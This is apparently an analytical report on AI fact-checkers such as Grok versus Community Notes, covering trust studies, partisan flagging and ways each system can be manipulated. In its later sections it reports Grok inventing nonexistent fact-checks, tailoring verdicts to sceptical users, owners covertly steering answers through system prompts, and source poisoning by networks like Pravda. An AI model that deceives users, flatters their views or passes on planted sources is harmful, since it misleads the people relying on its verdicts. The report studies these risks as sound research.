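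Readers who trust Community Notes might also take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. The effect may be weak on X, where notes are so rare that their absence means little. Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test for it with their data.

The requirement for agreement achieved very little in Los Angeles, since the rule against confirming notes would probably have kept the eight false ones hidden anyway. Its clearest benefit was helping to keep back a mistaken draft from X's own AI tool for collaborative notes. On the original viral post, the tool had checked that the screenshot was real and proposed a note, citing NBC News and Wikipedia, that said a batch had given Pratt no additional votes. The tool later corrected the draft.

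X could test the central claim about trust directly by lowering the threshold for a random group of users, so that they saw more notes on partisan posts, and surveying them over several months. If trust fell in either camp compared with users under the normal threshold, that would support keeping the threshold where it is. If it didn't, X would have little reason to keep hiding accurate notes like the 51 in Los Angeles.

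## Who accepts the verdict

A fast and accurate correction achieves little if readers dismiss it. Researchers have measured readers' reactions in several ways, and people often call all of them "trust", although they can give different answers:

- Stated trust is how trustworthy people say a fact-check or its source is.
- Belief change is how far people's view of a claim moves after they read a fact-check.
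- Legitimacy is whether people accept a source's right to decide, even when they think its decision is wrong.

People can distrust fact-checkers and still act on their warnings. Glauser describes a 2023 study led by Cameron Martel in which warning labels from fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%.

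People can also think a source is neutral without wanting it to decide. In a survey about Facebook moderation, summarised in a Stanford HAI policy brief, participants considered algorithms the most impartial option but expert panels more legitimate.

### Changing what people believe

*@Grok Is This True?* provides the most direct evidence on Grok, from a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. The comparison is loose because those studies used different claims and participants.

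When the researchers revealed which model had written a fact-check, responses to Grok split along party lines, but responses to Perplexity did not. Readers on X can always see from the account name that a reply comes from Grok, so their situation is closer to the version of the experiment that named the model.

People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. This doesn't prove that either group trusts its bot more, since some people tag a bot to win an argument or to mock it.

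An experiment with newer models suggests that people often choose a fact-checker that matches their politics but will also learn from one that doesn't. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, one that searched only left-leaning news outlets and one that searched only right-leaning ones. They instructed each chatbot to reflect the matching ideology and to cite a fact-checking source where possible.

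In one of the two studies, 293 participants chose a bot after seeing examples of the outlets each one used. Among them, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. In the other study, 412 participants used both bots. Everyone rated how much they trusted each headline on a five-point scale, discussed it with a bot, then rated it again. The researchers call this "trust", but it measures belief change, because participants rated the headlines and not the bots.

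| Headline and verdict | Average change, both bots used | Average change, bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A bot's perceived politics made little difference to how much people changed their trust in headlines. It mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the other side, where a bot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed moderate. It had no clear effect on how far trust in false headlines fell. No group rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change in trust may come from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected.

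Mistaken verdicts were also persuasive. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called a true headline true. A large change in belief therefore shows that a fact-checker is persuasive, which is useful only if its verdicts are usually correct.

An older model posed the same danger. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model rejected 90% of the false headlines, but it confirmed only 15% of the true ones, called 20% of them false and was unsure about the other 65%.

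ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by humans did, adding 18 percentage points to the gap between the shares of true and false headlines that participants believed. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by almost 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 points, though there were only two such headlines.

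Much of that failure came from a model that couldn't confirm recent news. The GPT-5.1 bots, which could search the web, correctly identified between 80% and 91% of true headlines, depending on the bot and the study. When they called a false headline unverifiable, people's trust in the headline fell instead of rising. But people still believed the bots' mistakes, so better accuracy has reduced the problem DeVerna and colleagues found but hasn't removed it.

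*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports another experiment, which tested the effect of telling people that an AI is biased. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation.

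Participants who talked to ChatGPT without a warning lowered their agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and saw a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect. They also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. The warning weakened ChatGPT's effect on both Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them.

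This seems to conflict with the small role of perceived politics in the headline experiments. One possible reason is that those participants had to infer a bot's politics from its sources and answers, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was against their side. People may also defend an existing economic opinion more strongly than a view of a headline they have just read. A politician who calls an assistant biased could make it less persuasive without showing that any of its answers are wrong, although ChatGPT kept 72% of its effect after the strongest warning.

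*Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in false claims about homelessness as effectively as expert ones.

### Why people say they trust notes

People report relatively high trust in Community Notes, but probably more because the notes include explanations than because a crowd wrote them. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. A control group saw the posts alone. The other participants saw the misleading posts with either a short flag from expert fact-checkers, a similar flag from community fact-checkers, or the full text of a real Community Note.

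| Correction | Average trust (0 to 1) | Increase in how misleading people rated misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community Note | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

The community flag scored slightly lower than the expert flag, so naming the crowd as the source did not increase trust. Trust rose when people saw an explanation. But no group saw an explanation by experts, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted that even more. An AI assistant can also give reasons and links, so this advantage isn't unique to crowds.

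Biden supporters trusted the notes more than Trump supporters did (0.68 versus 0.58), but replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust in both groups. The gain was smallest, at 2.3 points, when Trump supporters read corrections of posts that favoured their own side, compared with 6.4 points for Biden supporters in the same position. As in the research on reposts, the results cover only notes that had reached Helpful status.

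Evidence on stated trust in AI is less consistent. Jason Thatcher, co-author of a study forthcoming in MIS Quarterly, told the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) that conservatives trust human fact-checkers because they are familiar and predictable, while progressives perhaps trust the technology. His account fits poorly with Grok's largely Republican user base, though people may react differently to AI in general than to a product they associate with Elon Musk.

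Some of the variation probably comes from how people think machines work. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with 291 US adults, that trust depended on how far the interface triggered favourable assumptions about machines. But *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* cites a nationally representative survey in which Americans rated labels from algorithms as less effective than labels from professional fact-checkers. People may believe computers are objective without believing they are good at judging news.

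### Accepting a right to judge

Legitimacy matters most when people dislike a decision, because accepting a verdict they already agree with takes no trust in the process. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with each of several groups' decisions about whether online content was "harmfully misleading". Participants then rated each group's fairness, trustworthiness and right to decide, among other things, on seven-point scales.

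| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| 30 people representing the nation, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| 30 politically balanced people, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers, without discussion | 4.14 |
| Three politically balanced people, with no test or discussion | 3.61 |
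| Three users of the platform, with no test or discussion | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Ordinary people could therefore match experts, but only under certain conditions. A jury of 30 did better than a jury of three, but a jury of 3,000 did no better than one of 30. Letting jurors confer and requiring them to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also helped. A nationally representative jury did as well as a politically balanced one.

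Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who conferred, Democrats rated them below, and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans still valued expertise to some extent. They rated a basic expert panel above a basic lay jury, and a knowledge test raised their opinion of lay juries. Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans' doubts concern who the experts are more than what they know.

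Community Notes only partly resembles the successful juries. Its algorithm checks for agreement across camps, which serves some of the same purpose as political balance. But its raters choose which notes to rate, don't have to pass a news test, and don't have to discuss a note before rating it. These results support a randomly selected, qualified jury that deliberates more than they support the system X runs.

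The algorithm's rating, barely above a coin flip's, may be out of date as evidence against AI arbiters. Martel and colleagues ran the survey in July and August 2023, long before X users could tag Grok under a post. Participants also saw only the words "computer algorithm". They got no explanation of a decision and could not question it. People who have used an AI assistant for years might answer differently.

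The rating for the head of the company points to a separate risk. If people regard Grok as Musk's voice, those who don't think he has the right to judge may not accept even its well-argued answers as legitimate. There seems to be no published study of whether people in both parties see Grok this way.

### AI, crowd and expert labels side by side

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made the ideal comparison. Such a survey would show supporters of both parties the same correction, attributed to AI, a crowd or experts, and measure stated trust, belief change and legitimacy separately.

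The nearest equivalent study included only Republicans. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann showed 1,450 of them a simulated social media feed in September 2025. Its fictional posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Each post carried either no label or one from fact-checkers, "other users" or AI.

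Participants who used the feed at all engaged with 57.5% of the unlabelled false posts. AI labels lowered that by 2.3 percentage points, labels from other users by 2.1 and labels from fact-checkers by 1.0. The effect of the fact-checker labels was too small to distinguish from zero in the main analysis.

AI reliably outperformed fact-checkers, as Hegemann stresses in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025), but by only 1.3 points. AI did not differ significantly from other users, whose advantage over fact-checkers disappeared in some of the checks.

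Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but engagement can't show this. Engagement combines likes, shares and comments, so a comment attacking a false post counts the same as a share. Someone might also avoid a labelled post to escape embarrassment while still believing it. The "other users" label also doesn't test whether people value cross-party agreement, unless they already know how Community Notes works.

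Earlier comparisons gave different results. Hegemann cites a 2023 study that found no significant difference between fact-checking organisations, crowds and AI among Americans in general, and a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more willing to share. Attitudes may have changed as people got used to chatbots, but the studies also used different methods.

The available evidence leaves the main comparison incomplete:

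| Study | Sources tested | Measure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?* | Grok and Perplexity | Belief change | 1,592 Americans |
| He and colleagues | Left- and right-leaning chatbots | Belief change | 705 Americans |
| DeVerna and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 and human fact-checks | Belief, willingness to share | 2,159 Americans |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT, with and without a bias warning | Belief change | 2,144 Americans |
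| Drolsbach and colleagues | Expert flags, community flags and notes | Stated trust, belief change | 1,810 Americans |
| Martel and colleagues | Experts, lay juries and an algorithm | Legitimacy | 3,000 Americans |
| Hegemann | Fact-checkers, other users and AI | Engagement | 1,450 Republicans |

### Republicans' posts get more corrections

A system may also lose one party's acceptance because it corrects that party more often. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes that called posts misleading, written between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's politics from the accounts that person followed and, where needed, from an AI model's assessment of that person's posts.

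| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Proposed notes that reached Helpful status | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of all Helpful notes | 30.2% | 69.8% |

Republicans' posts received about 2.3 times as many Helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Using only one of the two methods that infer authors' politics from their connections lowers the ratio to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. Republicans' share was highest on health, at 81.9%, and lowest on the economy, at 63.7%.

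Grok and Perplexity also rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Chuai and colleagues cite research in which PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at roughly three times the rate of Democratic statements.

Crowd notes could be biased because contributors choose which posts get a note, and they tend to criticise the other party. If left-leaning contributors are more numerous or more active, Republicans will face more notes even if both parties post equally many falsehoods. *Request a Note* (2025) studied 98,685 posts that users had asked contributors to check. It found that the requests focused more on Democrats' posts, but contributors more often wrote notes on Republicans' posts. Contributors also favoured posts that were more misleading, so this difference alone doesn't prove that they were unfair.

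An even-handed fact-checker should flag one party's posts more often if a larger share of them are false. Suppose two parties write 1,000 posts each, and 100 of the first party's posts are false, compared with 50 of the second's. A perfect fact-checker would flag twice as many posts from the first party. To flag equal numbers, it would have to ignore some false posts or flag accurate ones.

Renault and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this reply. First, Democrats wrote more posts than Republicans in a random sample from X, so a larger volume of Republican posts can't explain the gap. Second, notes on Republicans' posts were more likely to succeed than notes on Democrats' posts, even after the researchers adjusted for the topic and for the size and activity of the poster's account. If left-leaning contributors were proposing many unfair notes, right-leaning raters should have blocked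 them, making notes on Republicans' posts less likely to succeed.

This is good evidence against the simplest charge of bias, but raters in one party may still be more willing than raters in the other to approve corrections of their own side. Suppose that notes on both parties' posts are equally accurate, and that each note needs approval from one Republican and one Democratic rater. Suppose also that raters in both parties approve 80% of notes correcting the other party, but Republican raters approve 45% of notes correcting Republicans, while Democratic raters approve 30% of notes correcting Democrats.

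Then 36% of the notes on Republicans' posts would pass (0.80 × 0.45), compared with 24% of those on Democrats' posts (0.80 × 0.30). That ratio of 1.5 is close to the real one (10.4% to 6.8%), but nobody has shown that raters behave this way.

The 2.3 ratio also shouldn't be read as a comparison of typical Democrats and Republicans. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* reports that the same 218,382 notes concerned 18,251 Republican accounts and 20,889 Democratic ones, or about seven proposed notes per Republican account and four per Democratic account. A few prolific or widely read Republican accounts could therefore explain much of the gap. Contributors can only criticise posts they see, but the random sample counted posts rather than views.

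### What agreement between systems can prove

Professional fact-checkers, a crowd and two AI bots all find more falsehoods in Republicans' posts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because the crowd's note writers and the bots both draw on professional fact-checks and news outlets. If those sources leaned left, all four systems could make the same mistake.

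The systems may also share a skewed selection of posts. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, both Democrats and Republicans are more likely to request fact-checks of Republicans' posts. This could be because those posts are more often dubious, or because provocative Republican accounts are more prominent on X. The bots rate only the posts people chose to question.

A system's result is weaker evidence if a left-leaning bias could easily have produced it. PolitiFact's ratings therefore add little for someone who already thinks PolitiFact favours Democrats. Grok's add more, because its owner promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI, though it still relies on mainstream sources. Notes rated helpful are probably the strongest evidence, because right-leaning raters also had to approve them.

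*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* cites research in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the quality of news outlets much as fact-checkers did, and tended to rate right-leaning outlets lower. That makes bias among fact-checkers a less convincing explanation, but most posts on X don't link to a news outlet, and even a poor outlet can publish a true story.

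The evidence favours a real difference between the parties in the posts that attracted notes in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't establish that Republicans post 2.3 times as many falsehoods. A better test of bias would use posts on which judges from both parties agreed, and count the accurate posts each system flagged and the false ones it missed. An even-handed system would make both kinds of error at similar rates for each party, even if it flagged one party more often.

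Even if a system passed this test, Republicans would be less likely to accept it because they would more often see it correct their own side. Drolsbach and colleagues found that people in both parties trusted corrections less when they agreed politically with the corrected post. Still, the Trump supporters in their experiment gave fact-checks in general an average trust rating of 0.56, slightly above the middle of the scale.

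## How an AI arbiter can be manipulated

When readers accept an assistant's verdicts, anyone who can change those verdicts gains influence over those readers. The company that runs Grok can change its verdicts by altering the model or its instructions. Outsiders can publish material for Grok's search to find, and users can influence an answer by how they word the question.

### The owner

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited the instructions for Grok's bot on X, and the bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. Neowin (2025) reported that xAI acknowledged the edit had bypassed its review process but didn't name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept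 talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

People noticed the May edit quickly because Grok raised the subject when nobody had asked about it. An edit that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

The July 2025 changes to Grok were company policy. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to PolitiFact, xAI added the instruction about media bias over the July 4 weekend, along with another telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

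The New York Times tested how changes to Grok's system prompt affected its answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates. This recreated the effect of old instructions, though not the exact bot that people had used on X.

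By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May 16 instructions, but under the July 6 instructions it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, so the instructions probably caused most of the slant.

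Musk has also intervened over individual answers. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Grok's answers have kept changing since then, but outsiders can't tell why. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10.

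When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals in this way. It averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strong liberals, depending on the stage of the conversation, and 0.83 with strong conservatives. Abortion is largely a value dispute, so this doesn't show that Grok's factual verdicts changed in the same way. Timoneda also couldn't establish whether the company intended the change.

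### Where the owner's control runs out

Grok has often contradicted Musk. In February 2025 Isaac Saul, founder of the news outlet Tangle, asked it to check Musk's last 1,000 posts. Grok rated 48% true, 22% false and 30% misleading or ill-informed, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Finds Over Half of His Tweets*. These figures are weak evidence about Musk's accuracy, because the totals were suspiciously round (480, 220 and 300) and Grok may not have checked every post. They do show that xAI hadn't stopped Grok from criticising Musk, though the test came before the changes of May and July.

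Grok has also criticised Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 and writes with its own model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used Grok as one of four AI judges of articles about members of government, and Grok rated Grokipedia's articles as biased.

Grokipedia seems to have a slant, but one that an owner would be unlikely to order. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. The program rated nine in ten Republicans' biographies as more conservative than Wikipedia's, but only about half of Democrats'. It rated the most liberal politicians' biographies as more liberal than Wikipedia's. The program can't reliably distinguish supporting a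 politician from describing that politician's views, so some of these differences may come from Grokipedia describing those views more fully.

Koch and Posztos also checked for favouritism toward Musk's allies. They found no clear difference between 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent at least $100,000 and 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

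Other tests suggest that Musk has struggled to change Grok's overall political leaning. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers still leaned left more often than not in a later Washington Post test. Training probably gives a model tendencies that a few lines of instructions can't fully reverse.

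An owner who wants to mislead people, however, can change the AI's answer on one subject with a single sentence in the system prompt, at almost no cost and without changing its whole outlook. A false verdict about one candidate in the last days of a campaign could do more damage than a slight lean on 41 survey questions.

### The sources

Anyone who can publish online can try to influence what an assistant's search finds. Some of this is ordinary campaigning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Partisan websites also benefit when an assistant treats them as neutral. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who wrote in Politico that voters were receiving partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral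 news summaries".

An October 2026 experiment suggests that search can strongly affect how a model answers political questions. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the API to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races, and told them not to hedge. Among answers naming a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time, according to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. When the researchers turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the races. Because they made both changes at once, search may not explain the whole difference.

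Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Choosing a candidate is a value judgment, so these percentages don't measure factual errors. GPT also leaned strongly, though nothing in the experiment suggests that OpenAI asked for this, so a strong lean isn't proof of deliberate manipulation.

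The Pravda network is the best-known effort to spread falsehoods through sources that AI models may read. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. They have few human readers, so researchers suspected that the intended audience was search engines and AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A study published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found such claims in about 5% of answers from four chatbots.

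The questions explain at least some of this difference. NewsGuard tested falsehoods that it knew the network had spread, and some of its questions were worded as if these were true. The Harvard journal's study found that the chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. Almost every breaking story has little reputable coverage in its first hours. Running a network of websites takes money and sustained work, but ordinary users can fill the gap in coverage with a rumour for free, as they did in Los Angeles.

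The "No Kings" video of October 2025 shows how an assistant can make a weak source look strong. *Grok inspired Misinformation* reports that as thousands of people asked about MSNBC's footage, Grok told them it came from the Women's March of January 2017. Grok cited an unapproved draft by an AI note writer, which offered no evidence for that date, and "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist.

The claim was easy to disprove. Image searches found no copy of the footage from before October 2025, and the trees had different amounts of foliage in the two years. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the video was new. CJR reported that the AI note writer eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake. Grok took two days to correct itself. Accounts differ on whether Senator Ted Cruz, who repeated the claim, relied on a screenshot of the note or on Grok.

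Nobody has shown that anyone planned this, but Grok treated a proposed note as if it were approved, and someone could deliberately exploit that weakness. X's software already records each note's status, so X could reduce the risk by keeping unapproved notes out of the evidence Grok uses.

Grokipedia could let a single owner influence what other companies' AI assistants say. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to earlier research reported by Koch and Posztos. Grokipedia has not reviewed user edits since about April.

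Readers are most likely to notice a planted source if they can open it, but most of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren sampled didn't name or link to any source.

### The user

A user can change a verdict by revealing an opinion. Timoneda also tested six assistants on climate change, scoring answers from 0 to 10, where 10 matched the scientific consensus. For four of them, average scores differed by less than 0.2 between strong sceptics and users who strongly accepted the evidence. Grok averaged 9.64 when the user revealed no opinion but 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it sided with them and called the warming mostly natural. When users pressed for a direct answer, Grok moved closer to the consensus.

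Users can have a similar effect without intending it. Just before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift, according to preliminary results in Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, which a reader would struggle to notice. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

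A screenshot can mislead even when the answer in it is real. Grok gave conflicting answers about the fake airport video in June 2025, so someone on either side could have shared only the answers that supported their side. Screenshots also leave out the earlier conversation and the user's settings.

PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, reported in November on screenshots in which Grok recommended voting for every Democrat on a Virginia ballot. Less than a year later, Convovo's much larger test found that Grok chose Republicans. The version and the wording differed, but nobody could have judged Grok's general behaviour from the screenshots alone. Musk and his company also used selected answers to promote Grok 4.20 as "non-woke" in March 2026, Miller reported for Fox News.

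This kind of manipulation is free. Anyone can check a screenshot by asking the question again, but a different answer doesn't prove the screenshot is fake, because Grok's answers to the same question vary. Companies can make leading questions less effective. For example, *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 instruction that let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question.

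### What a slanted arbiter could achieve

Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive when people agree to a long conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI model or a human persuader. AI moved opinions more than ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters did. It moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

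Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a secretly biased assistant in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Others used a normal chatbot, and some of those then had one openly persuasive conversation.

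| Experiment | What the AI did | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation, typically about 14 minutes | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert arguments | 1 point |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 21 points |

The 12.9 and 21 aren't directly comparable, because 12.9 is a change on a 100-point scale and 21 is a change in the percentage choosing one of two answers. Comparing 1 with 21 is more informative because both come from the same study. Covert persuasion probably had little effect partly because the policy seldom came up.

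A slanted fact-check falls between the two kinds of persuasion. The user has already raised the subject and wants a verdict, but usually gets one short reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims the AI made. Limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced that number from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and cut its persuasive effect by about 4 points. A single Grok reply on X has room for only a few checkable claims.

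As a rough illustration, suppose a tenth of voters discuss one policy with a slanted assistant. If each moves 12.9 points, average opinion among all voters shifts by 1.3 points at first, and the shift shrinks to about 0.2 points several months later. If the assistant is only as persuasive as the covert chatbot, the average shifts by 0.1 points. The 1.3-point shift might matter in a close election if the conversations happened in the final days, though people don't vote on one policy alone.

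On a single viral post, an AI arbiter's wrong verdicts may be limited more by how few people see them than by how persuasive they are. If all 312 of Grok's replies about the airport video had been wrong, and each had received the median 44 impressions, X would have displayed them about 13,700 times, compared with more than 6.8 million views of the video. The true total would probably have been higher, but most viewers would never have seen a wrong reply. A wrong verdict does more damage if a politician or a popular account repeats it.

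People who see a false verdict may not recognise it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed models either to promote or to debunk a conspiracy theory. The models could substantially change beliefs in both directions, and participants reported more trust in AI after it had promoted the theory. Later corrections reversed the effect. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but an owner who wants to mislead people can leave that instruction out.

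Deliberately steering a model seems more dangerous than its ordinary political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side, but that their natural slant had no measurable effect. Grok may be a relatively weak tool for persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Grok was the least persuasive of the seven.

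Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of these laboratory effects in the real world. That fits the weak result for covert persuasion, although a small slant spread over many private conversations would leave little evidence.

### How well the defences work

Publishing a system prompt helps outsiders detect changes to it. xAI's public log let Willison (2025) follow the company's July 2025 repairs line by line, including an instruction not to trust search results about Grok's own identity and preferences. But much of what shapes an answer isn't in the prompt. The Decoder pointed out that the official prompt contained no instruction for Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions. People discovered this behavior because Grok displayed its intermediate reasoning.

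The published prompt may also be incomplete. Convovo's researchers found additional instructions, invisible to the user, in some requests to Grok, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review and to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. These measures protect against a rogue employee but not against an owner who approves the change.

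Outside audits can catch changes from any cause because they examine the answers, but they have to cover different kinds of users. If refusals count as neutral, Grok's average score on abortion moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 between the two versions Timoneda tested, which hides how differently the newer version treated liberals. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. Auditors also need to keep some of their test questions private, because companies could tune a model to do well on published ones.

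Audits also need to test the product that people use. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's voting question, although the models often answered it through the API. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the default consumer models of six developers. Its questions include disputed claims about elections in each state it covers.

Regulators could demand internal records that auditors can't see, but they may have political aims of their own. An opinion article in The New Republic criticises a Federal Trade Commission statement that warns of chatbot companies altering answers for ideological reasons. According to the article, the statement's only example concerns Anthropic, and xAI appears just once, in a footnote about advertising.

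Ordinary users can compare assistants from different companies. If one assistant's owner has changed its verdict, the others will probably disagree, which at least gives the user a reason to look at the evidence. Comparison works less well against planted sources, because several assistants may find the same false page. It also can't show which assistant is right, so a reader checking the Los Angeles rumour would still have needed the county's log.

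## How a bridging crowd can be manipulated

Outsiders who want to control what Community Notes shows have to influence its ratings. They can try to get a bad note displayed by faking agreement between camps, or to keep a good note hidden, which only requires disagreement.

### Why a veto is easier

Proposed notes stay hidden by default, so someone who wants to suppress one is pushing it towards the usual outcome. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88.1% of 1.85 million notes had Needs More Ratings status and 7.9% were Helpful.

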